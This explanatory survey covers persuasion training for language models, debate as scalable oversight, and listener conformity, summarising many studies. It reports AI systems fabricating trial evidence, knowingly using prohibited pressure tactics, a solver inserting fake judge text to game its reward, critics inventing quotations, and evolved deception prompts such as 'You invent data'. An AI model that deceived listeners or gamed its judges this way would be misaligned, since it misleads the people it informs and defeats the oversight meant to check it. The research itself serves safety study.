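The assigned position and the reward can each cause harm. The assignment does so when a speaker must argue for the wrong answer, because it then loses reward by sharing true evidence. The reward is also at fault, because even a speaker arguing for the right answer earns as much for invented evidence as for true evidence. Experiments can separate the two effects by changing the reward while keeping the position fixed, or by having an untrained speaker defend a falsehood.

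### Training a persuader on a listener's agreement

In ToMAP, Han and colleagues trained persuaders with 3 billion parameters on claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The claims are controversial, so there is no answer key. The listener's prompt makes it start out opposed to the claim. After each exchange, it rates both the claim and its opposite from 0 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement), because language models sometimes agree with both. The trainer combines the ratings into an agreement score S between 0 and 1:

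S = 1/2 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) ÷ 8

The reward for a message depends on whether S rises or falls:

if S rises: reward = (S after − S before) ÷ (1 − S before)

if S falls: reward = (S after − S before) ÷ S before

The persuader's reward is therefore the fraction of the remaining disagreement that it removes, or minus the fraction of the existing agreement that it removes. If we treat a listener's belief in B as its agreement, message 2 raises agreement from 1/4 to 1/2, for a reward of +1/3 per listener, and message 1 lowers it from 1/4 to 1/6, for a reward of −1/3 per listener.

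This scaling gives the largest rewards for the last steps toward full agreement. Moving a listener from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.5, while moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 earns 0.125. Gains and losses also no longer cancel as they did in Among Us. A persuader that lets a listener slip from 0.9 to 0.8 loses only 0.11, then earns 0.5 for winning it back. Han and colleagues avoid teaching this trick because they train each message only on its immediate effect.

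In the full method, the persuader also lists three likely objections before it writes, and a small classifier predicts how strongly the listener holds each one. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, over three sets of claims. Only the first listener took part in training.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
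| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, persuasion training | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, persuasion training | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Training more than doubled the effect on the listener used in training, and the Llama persuader's gains transferred to both other listeners. The Qwen persuader's gains did not transfer to Phi-4, which it persuaded less well after plain persuasion training than before. Some of what a persuader learns is therefore specific to the listener it trained with.

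The comparison with GPT-4o applies only to this kind of test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The model rankings from the eight tests with reliable scores were only weakly correlated (0.25 on average). Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. One reason is that some models refuse manipulative tasks and a refusal counts as a failure to persuade, so the scores reflect willingness as well as ability.

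Persuasion training doesn't have to make a model's style worse. In GPT-4o's classification of the arguments, the ToMAP persuader conceded points, sought common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model. It also relied less on rhetoric and appeals to authority, and cited evidence slightly more often. But the classification doesn't measure whether the evidence is true.

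### Selective honesty and the rational listener

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The speaker commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the listener knows the rule and draws correct conclusions from it.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true, and a listener accepts a claim only if it is at least 50% likely to be true. The speaker is rewarded for each claim the listener accepts. It announces that it will endorse every true claim and a quarter of the false ones, which makes 20 true and 20 false endorsements. An endorsed claim is then 50% likely to be true, so the listener accepts all 40. If the speaker had endorsed only the true claims, the listener would have accepted 20. The listener makes no error of reasoning, but it judges only 80 of the 100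 claims correctly, the same number as if it had rejected them all.

The theory also implies that a speaker cannot, on average, make a rational listener more favourable if the listener knows the speaker's rule. The listener in the example starts with a belief of 20% in every claim and ends with 50% in 40 of them and 0% in the other 60, so its average belief is still 20%. The speaker gains only because the listener acts once its belief crosses a threshold. ToMAP's listeners became more favourable by 17 to 24 points on average, so either they don't reason like this rational listener or their starting opinions, which the prompt imposed, were not well founded.

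Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a training method on this theory. A listener chooses one of seven positions on a claim, from opposition to support, and a speaker earns

reward = score of the listener's position after the message − score expected from its starting belief

The score depends only on how favourable the position is to the claim. In the general form of the method, the speaker's prompt includes the true state of the world, but the truth has no effect on this reward. The speaker also does not commit to a rule that the listener can see. It writes its message after learning the facts, so nothing in the training enforces the selective honesty that the theory assumes.

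Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a frozen Llama-3.1-8B listener. The trained model's persuasive gains became comparable to those of much larger models. According to a summary of *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, the learned strategies also worked on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This finding and the results for ToMAP's Llama persuader suggest that different models share some of the weaknesses that persuaders learn to exploit.

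### Reading a listener's belief at every turn

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, read the probabilities inside a frozen listener, which gives a finer measure than asking the listener for its opinion. Their method, PROBE-RPO, trains a persuader on conversations about topics such as health care, money and work. Each listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure.

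After every reply, the trainer copies the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. The trainer reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and discards the copy, so the questions don't affect the conversation. The belief score B is the average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions, and a message earns

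belief reward = (B after − B before) ÷ 2

If the only question were "Is the answer B?" and the two probabilities added up to 1, this would equal the change in the listener's belief, and message 2 would again earn 0.25 per listener. The persuader also receives an outcome reward of +3 if the listener accepts the proposal, +1 if it accepts with a condition, −1 if it doesn't decide and −3 if it refuses. A judge model's rating of the persuader's strategy raises or lowers this outcome reward by up to 2.

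The table shows how often the listener fully accepted the proposal in 120 new scenarios. All the trained persuaders started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Best untrained model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 25.8% |
| Trained on the listener's decision | 24.2% |
| Trained on the decision and the judge's rating | 35.8% |
| Trained on belief alone | 19.2% |
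| Trained on all three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% |

The belief reward helped only at a moderate weight. Doubling the weight reduced acceptance to 30.0%, although listeners' final belief scores were just as high. The persuader trained this way had learned to make listeners receptive without getting them to agree. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and the researchers compared checkpoints on these same scenarios, so the exact margins are uncertain.

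PROBE-RPO also worked on listeners it had not trained with. On a subset of 60 scenarios, full acceptance was 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% with the training listener. Its main technique was to ask about the listener's concerns, which it did in about 80% of its opening messages, then propose detailed plans and request a commitment. This looks harmless and even useful. However, the three questions do not cover whether the persuader's statements are true or whether accepting would be good for the listener. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about felt pressure, which could discourage manipulation but would not detect a convincing falsehood.

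### The effect of a false position

An untrained speaker can make a listener much less accurate by arguing for wrong answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 55.85% of them correctly at first. After three rounds of arguments for wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 27.32%, averaged over seven persuasive techniques, so it had given up 51% of its right answers. Arguments for the right answer corrected 85% of its mistakes, raising its accuracy to 93.52%.

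The true arguments therefore had an advantage. With a listener like this, a speaker that knew the right answer and could choose its position would usually earn more by arguing for the truth, even under a reward that ignored truth. Assigning the position removes that choice, so a speaker that must defend a wrong answer can only look for the arguments that work best in the half of cases where the listener gives way. The title of an August 2026 paper by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues makes a similar point: *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*.

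### The effect of the reward

The clearest separation comes from an experiment in which the speaker's side never changed. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A Qwen3 model always plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a frozen model, that the accused is guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, its reward is

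reward = juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

The prosecutor's position may be right or wrong, but it must rely on a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model can identify unsupported claims. In one 1804 case, Francis Smith was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood after rumours of a ghost had alarmed the neighbourhood. The prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, but the evidence did not support this claim.

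When the juror started with a 10% belief in guilt, training increased the average rise in that belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the smaller model fabricated something in nearly every trial with this juror and in 73% of trials with a juror that started at 50%. The prosecutor argued the same side with the same evidence before and after training, so being assigned that side cannot explain the increase in fabrication. Both models also fabricated more after training when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

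Honest arguments also earned reward. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the difficulty of the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with a conviction, but logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief. The reward doesn't require dishonesty, but the model can use whichever method it discovers first, and inventing a fact is easier than finding a better argument in a fixed list.

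Some of the fabrications were unintentional. When the researchers asked the models whether fabricated claims were supported, later checkpoints accepted more of these claims than earlier ones did, and the models made more mistakes while playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. Persuasion training had weakened their ability to recognise their own fabrications. An additional training objective made the models almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they still used about as many prohibited strategies as before. Telling the models which strategies were acceptable and training them on honest examples each helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared during persuasion training. The models sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that a strategy was prohibited just before they used it.

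Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each of 11 prohibited strategies that appeared in a conversation. The juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, so using three of them would cancel the reward for even a complete success. The smaller model used 57% fewer prohibited strategies per trial and the larger one 55% fewer, while their persuasive gains still grew by 27% and 26%. When the models first learned from honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, prohibited strategies fell by 72% and 61%, and persuasive gains grew by 31% and 49%. The prosecutor still had to argue for guilt, so these improvements also came from the reward and the initial training, not from a change of side.

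The penalty reduced pressure tactics more than fabrication and other distortions, possibly because it counts each strategy only once per conversation. A prosecutor that has invented one fact therefore receives no further penalty for that strategy if it invents more. The same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the violations afterwards, so some of the apparent improvement may come from violations worded in ways the model missed.

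Competition can reduce a speaker's accuracy even without an assigned falsehood or an opposing side. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay truthful. Simulated audiences chose between two versions, and the models learned to imitate the winning ones. In some runs, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

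Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in disinformation from a Qwen model, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of its posts, while its posts won 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model. A Llama model also became more popular, winning 52.4% of contests, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3-point sales advantage with a 14% relative increase in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point advantage produced a 5.7% relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. A model can therefore become more popular and less accurate even when it isn't assigned a falsehood to argue for, but the size of this effect depends on the model and the task.

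### Human audiences

With people, too, gains in persuasion have come with losses in accuracy, although the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades them. The main evidence is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that argued for an assigned position. In one experiment, a reward model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most, and the system sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 2.3 percentage points, from a reported baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The position was assigned with or without the reward model, so selecting for persuasion accounts for both changes. Training on successful conversations instead raised accuracy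 by 4.9 points without making the models significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. But instructing a model to fabricate information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no additional effect after accounting for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the quantity of apparent evidence, and models that produce more of it make more mistakes. El and Zou's only test with people also found a gain in persuasion, with participants preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). In a separate accuracy check, the share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product had risen from 2.3% to 2.6%.

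## Debaters rewarded for winning over a judge

The trained prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment faced no defence lawyer who could point out that it had invented evidence. In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Each debater is still rewarded for persuading the judge, but its opponent has an incentive to expose any falsehoods. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were then too weak for a real test, so the three relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment.

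### When the truth is the winning side

Suppose one debater in the example discussion argues for A with message 1, the true evidence, and another argues for B with message 2, the misleading case. Message 1 triples the odds of A against each other option, and message 2 does the same for B. A judge that treats the messages as independent evidence gives A and B a probability of 3/8 each. The debater for A can break this tie by showing why message 2 is misleading. If the judge then disregards message 2, its belief in A rises to 1/2 and its belief in B falls to 1/6.

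Now let each debater choose its side. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the true answer when the debaters disagree, and suppose each wins half the time when they agree. A debater's chance of winning is:

| | Opponent argues for the truth | Opponent argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Debater argues for the truth | 1/2 | q |
| Debater argues for a falsehood | 1 − q | 1/2 |

Whatever the opponent does, a debater does better by arguing for the truth if q is above 1/2 and for the falsehood if q is below 1/2. The case for rewarding persuasion therefore depends on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute before the given judge. This has to remain true after training has improved the arguments on both sides. It also has to be true of most individual questions, because a debater that can recognise the exceptions will learn to argue for the falsehood on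 those.

Exposing invented evidence may not be enough to deter a debater from inventing it. Suppose the debater for A has no true evidence and sends message 3, the invented evidence. If the opponent exposes it and the judge ignores the message, the debater is no worse off than if it had sent nothing. Inventing evidence hurts the debater only if it takes up space that a true argument could have filled, or if the judge trusts the debater less afterwards.

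A debater can also hide an error in an argument with so many steps that its opponent cannot find it. Theorists call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) belongs to a line of research that designs debate rules with provable guarantees. This research has made progress on the problem with a set of rules called prover–estimator debate.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

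*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. A program marked any quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those quotations.

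The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues unopposed and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant defended the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, which gave the judge the same amount of text to read as in debate.

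Khan and colleagues had their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. They did not train any weights. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

| What the judge had | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
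| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

More importantly, in a tournament of 20 debaters, those that won more often overall also had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. Judges were more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other. The trend reversed in consultancy, where selecting more persuasive arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers, so selection can improve arguments for wrong answers more, including through deceptive approaches.

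Verified quotations were an important part of debate's success. Judges did worse when the debaters could not quote the story and better when they could only quote it, so the debaters' own arguments helped the wrong side. The researchers acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer is correct. This is the same problem as in message 3, and the quotation checker solves much of it here.

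### Training debaters by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the debaters' weights. It used the same collection of stories and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which debated copies of itself over two turns. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the trainer played out the rest of the debate after each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's assigned answer. Training then made the higher-reward speech more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference in reward. The method resembles C3's replay, but its score is the judge's confidence, which requires no answer key.

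The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on earlier human judgments and used it as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to exploit.

Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more persuasive, with the judge agreeing with them in about half of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The debate result is direct evidence that rewarding persuasion can make a listener more accurate, although the gain was small, half of the debaters were always arguing for a wrong answer, and the speakers became no more honest.

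The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' skills also transferred better to a different judge. Their win rates with the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Consultants seem to have learned what worked on the training judge, just as some persuaders trained without an opponent learned what worked on one listener.

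Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy to find out why debate helped. The figures are averages over the stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, in separate judgments that are then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who can answer each other | 77% |

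Most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. Everything else, including rebuttal, added only two points. Judges were just as accurate after single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiment too, language-model judges did best after one or two rounds. These debates seem to have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence for both answers, whereas the original argument for debate relies on debaters exposing each other's falsehoods.

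### When the judge can see the whole problem

If debate works by supplying evidence from a hidden text, it should help less when there is no hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered without help.

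Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify a condition that may explain such mixed results. In their version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to accept its objections without checking them. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the condition is plausible because a critic that is no better than the judge at assessing solutions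 has little to contribute.

Heavier training also showed that debaters can easily exploit a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen judge. The solver's reward, r, was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, often by inserting text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure in models that train against their own judgments with no reference answer.

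With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. But the critic had to be limited to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver also became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

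The critics protected the solver's training without becoming honest themselves. One version of the prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objecting to everything, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly under this truth-anchored reward with a frozen listener. It learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was its own task, so lack of ability was not the main obstacle. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or that the verdicts were too noisy.

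### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compares the two goals directly. Its method, DebateQD, searches for good prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It starts with 35 short instructions in seven categories, such as rationality, authority and deception. In each generation, debaters using these prompts argue about stories the judge cannot read. DebateQD then drops the weaker half of each category, and a language model writes new variants of the rest. As a control, one category keeps its worst prompts instead.

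For persuasion, each prompt gets an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it wins. For truth, two prompts get a joint rating based on how often the judge reaches the right answer after a debate using both. The researchers then measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones.

Selecting prompts for persuasion rather than truth gave a smaller gap between performance on the original questions and on new ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The difference was as large as 13.94 percentage points. Prompts selected for truth often did better on the original questions, but those selected for persuasion frequently matched or beat them on new ones. Persuasion's advantage was clearest with very few questions, sometimes only three for selection and three for testing. With 100 questions and a 32-billion-parameter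 model, selecting for truth gave a slightly smaller gap, by 1.61 points.

The comparison also changes how prompts are rated, as well as the goal. A prompt selected for persuasion is rated on its own wins, while one selected for truth shares its rating with a partner, which brings back the credit assignment problem of a team reward. The smaller gap could come partly from the individual ratings. Scoring each prompt separately for truth, such as by how much its messages change the judge's belief in the right answer, would make the comparison fairer.

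DebateQD also shows the risk of selecting for persuasion. In one run, prompts in the rationality category led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts in the deception category overtook them in the last two. The deception prompts evolved from instructions such as "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal.

### Arguing for what a model already believes

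When debaters choose their own sides, they can only argue for what they believe, which may be wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had them argue both sides before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. This supports the assumption that lying is harder than telling the truth, if arguing against one's beliefs counts as lying.

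If the models tend to share opinions, debaters may do better when defending their own views because the judge often holds those views too. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, largely regardless of who was arguing. A separate model that compared individual arguments rated those against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. When debaters could choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. Even if sincere arguments do have an advantage, it would help a debater that is confidently wrong as much as one that is right.

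### From judges to peers

A peer in a discussion usually has an answer before it reads anyone else's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who also started with an answer. The judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

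| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved after a debate but not after hearing a single consultant. The models' results ranged from a modest gain to a large loss, although Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debate than people did, but the debaters could still talk them out of a right answer.

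The researchers also had panels of judges discuss the debates, which is closer to a conversation among peers. They prompted some judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while judges in an incorrect minority adopted it in 8.6%. In panels drawn from five different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Still, MAPoRL's main experiments and CoSIR both used copies of one model, the setting where the assumption that truth has the advantage looks weakest. Elasky and colleagues also found that a critic needs an advantage in judging answers to be helpful, and copies of one model have no general advantage over one another.

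Debate also differs in that the judge earns nothing for either side's victory. If two peers argue for different answers and each earns reward only for persuading the other, a peer can avoid losing by refusing to change its mind, and the better argument may have no effect. Debate avoids this by having a third party decide who wins. Peers that both speak and listen would need a separate reward for reaching the right answer themselves, like the listening loss in Among Us.

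Finally, both debaters in the story experiments have read the same text, so either can contradict a false account of it, and the quotation checker also protects the judge. Neither safeguard exists when agents hold private evidence. In the HiddenBench evacuation problem, only one agent knows that a dam is about to release water. If that agent claimed the dam was secure, no teammate would have the information to refute the claim, even if doing so would earn a large reward.

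## Training listeners to accept good arguments and resist bad ones

When no teammate can refute a false claim, each listener has to decide how much to trust the speaker. Rewards for influence and persuasion depend on that decision. If the listener accepts bad arguments as readily as good ones, these rewards do not train the speaker to favor good ones.

### How the listener sets the speaker's incentive

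Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a speaker earns 1 if the listener adopts the answer it argues for and 0 otherwise. A credulous listener adopts whatever it hears. A discerning listener adopts an answer with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The speaker's expected reward is:

| What the speaker does | Credulous listener | Discerning listener |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and argues for it | 1 | 0.8 |
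| Knows the answer and argues against it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Has a view that is 70% likely to be right and argues for it | 1 | 0.62 |
| Has a view that is 70% likely to be right and argues against it | 1 | 0.38 |

Honest and dishonest speakers receive the same reward with the credulous listener, but honest speakers receive more with the discerning one. The discerning listener also rewards accuracy, so an honest speaker whose views are right 90% of the time receives 0.74, compared with 0.62 for one whose views are right 70% of the time.

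Let a be the probability that the listener adopts a right answer, b the probability that it adopts a wrong one, and q the probability that the speaker's view is right. Then

advantage of honesty = (a − b) × (2q − 1)

The gap a − b measures the listener's discernment. A listener that never changes its mind has no discernment, because a and b are both zero. Making a listener more stubborn therefore improves the speaker's incentive only if the listener's resistance to wrong answers increases more than its resistance to right ones.

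With an answer key, the speaker is no longer rewarded for wrong answers, but its reward still depends on the listener. If the listener adopts the right answer as soon as the speaker states it, the speaker has no reason to add evidence. Many models behave almost this way. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, stating the right answer for three turns without evidence corrected 84.4% of seven open-weight models' mistakes, while arguing for it with evidence corrected 82.7%. Stating a wrong answer overturned 76.0% of their right answers, and arguing for it with evidence overturned 74.0%. Evidence did affect GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but it increased their acceptance of wrong answers (from 32.2% to 40.9%) slightly more than their acceptance of right ones (from 78.1% to 85.8%).

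### Discussions that lose right answers

Agents that are poor at telling good arguments from bad ones can make a whole group less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' reasoning. The researchers compared the majority's answer before and after discussion on CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K.

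Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The accuracy of a group of three GPT-4o-mini copies changed by less than a percentage point on every test. Many of the smaller changes are within sampling error, but the agents also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it.

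Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that each right answer would earn a payoff of 1 and each wrong one 0, and instructed them to maximise their total. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The prompt described the payoff without training the models on it, and gave them no new way to tell which peers were right.

Even a discerning listener can lose accuracy if it is usually right to begin with. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, express the effect of listening as

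change in accuracy = (1 − p) × U − p × L

where p is the listener's accuracy alone, U is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and L is the share of its right answers that it gives up. Suppose the discerning listener from the example always meets a speaker who disagrees with it. Then U is 0.8 and L is 0.2. If the listener is right 80% of the time alone, it gains 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and loses 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the discussion achieves nothing. If it is right 90% of the time, the discussion costs it 10 percentage points.

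### Why instructions to stand firm do not help

The most extensive test of such instructions, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), covers 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone and was then told that four peers agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had got right, 54.8% of those on GPQA (difficult science questions) and 71.0% of those on SimpleQA (obscure facts). Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But when four peers disagreed, the models also gave up 14.7% of the MMLU answers and 34.4% of the GPQA answers that they had kept when a single peer disagreed.

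The researchers measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. They tested five prompts that required an immediate answer, including one they had written to make models decide on the merits. On MMLU and GPQA, every prompt reduced receptivity by more than it increased resistance. On MMLU, the strongest prompt, which asked models to reflect on their answers, raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. In the formula, these prompts lowered b but lowered a by more, so a speaker would have less incentive to be honest with such a listener.

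Asking the model to reason step by step before answering was the one exception, and only for some questions. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs a way to check the answer that doesn't depend on its peers. They expect a search or calculation tool would also provide this, but they haven't tested it.

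Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that models gave up their beliefs sooner under repeated persuasion when they also had to state how confident they were. A trainer who measures persuasion by asking a listener for its confidence could therefore make that listener easier to persuade, unless the trainer keeps the question out of the conversation, as in Among Us.

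### Preference data that cover both directions

Training can make models better at both accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced an early method for this, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT). Two small models discussed trivia questions, taking turns as persuader and listener. At each turn, the persuader wrote a logical, an emotional and an authority-based appeal, and the listener wrote one reply inclined to accept and one inclined to resist. The researchers recorded the resulting versions of each discussion as a branching tree. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

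Each reply in the tree then received

score = 1 if the reply's own answer is right (otherwise 0) + the scores of all its direct continuations

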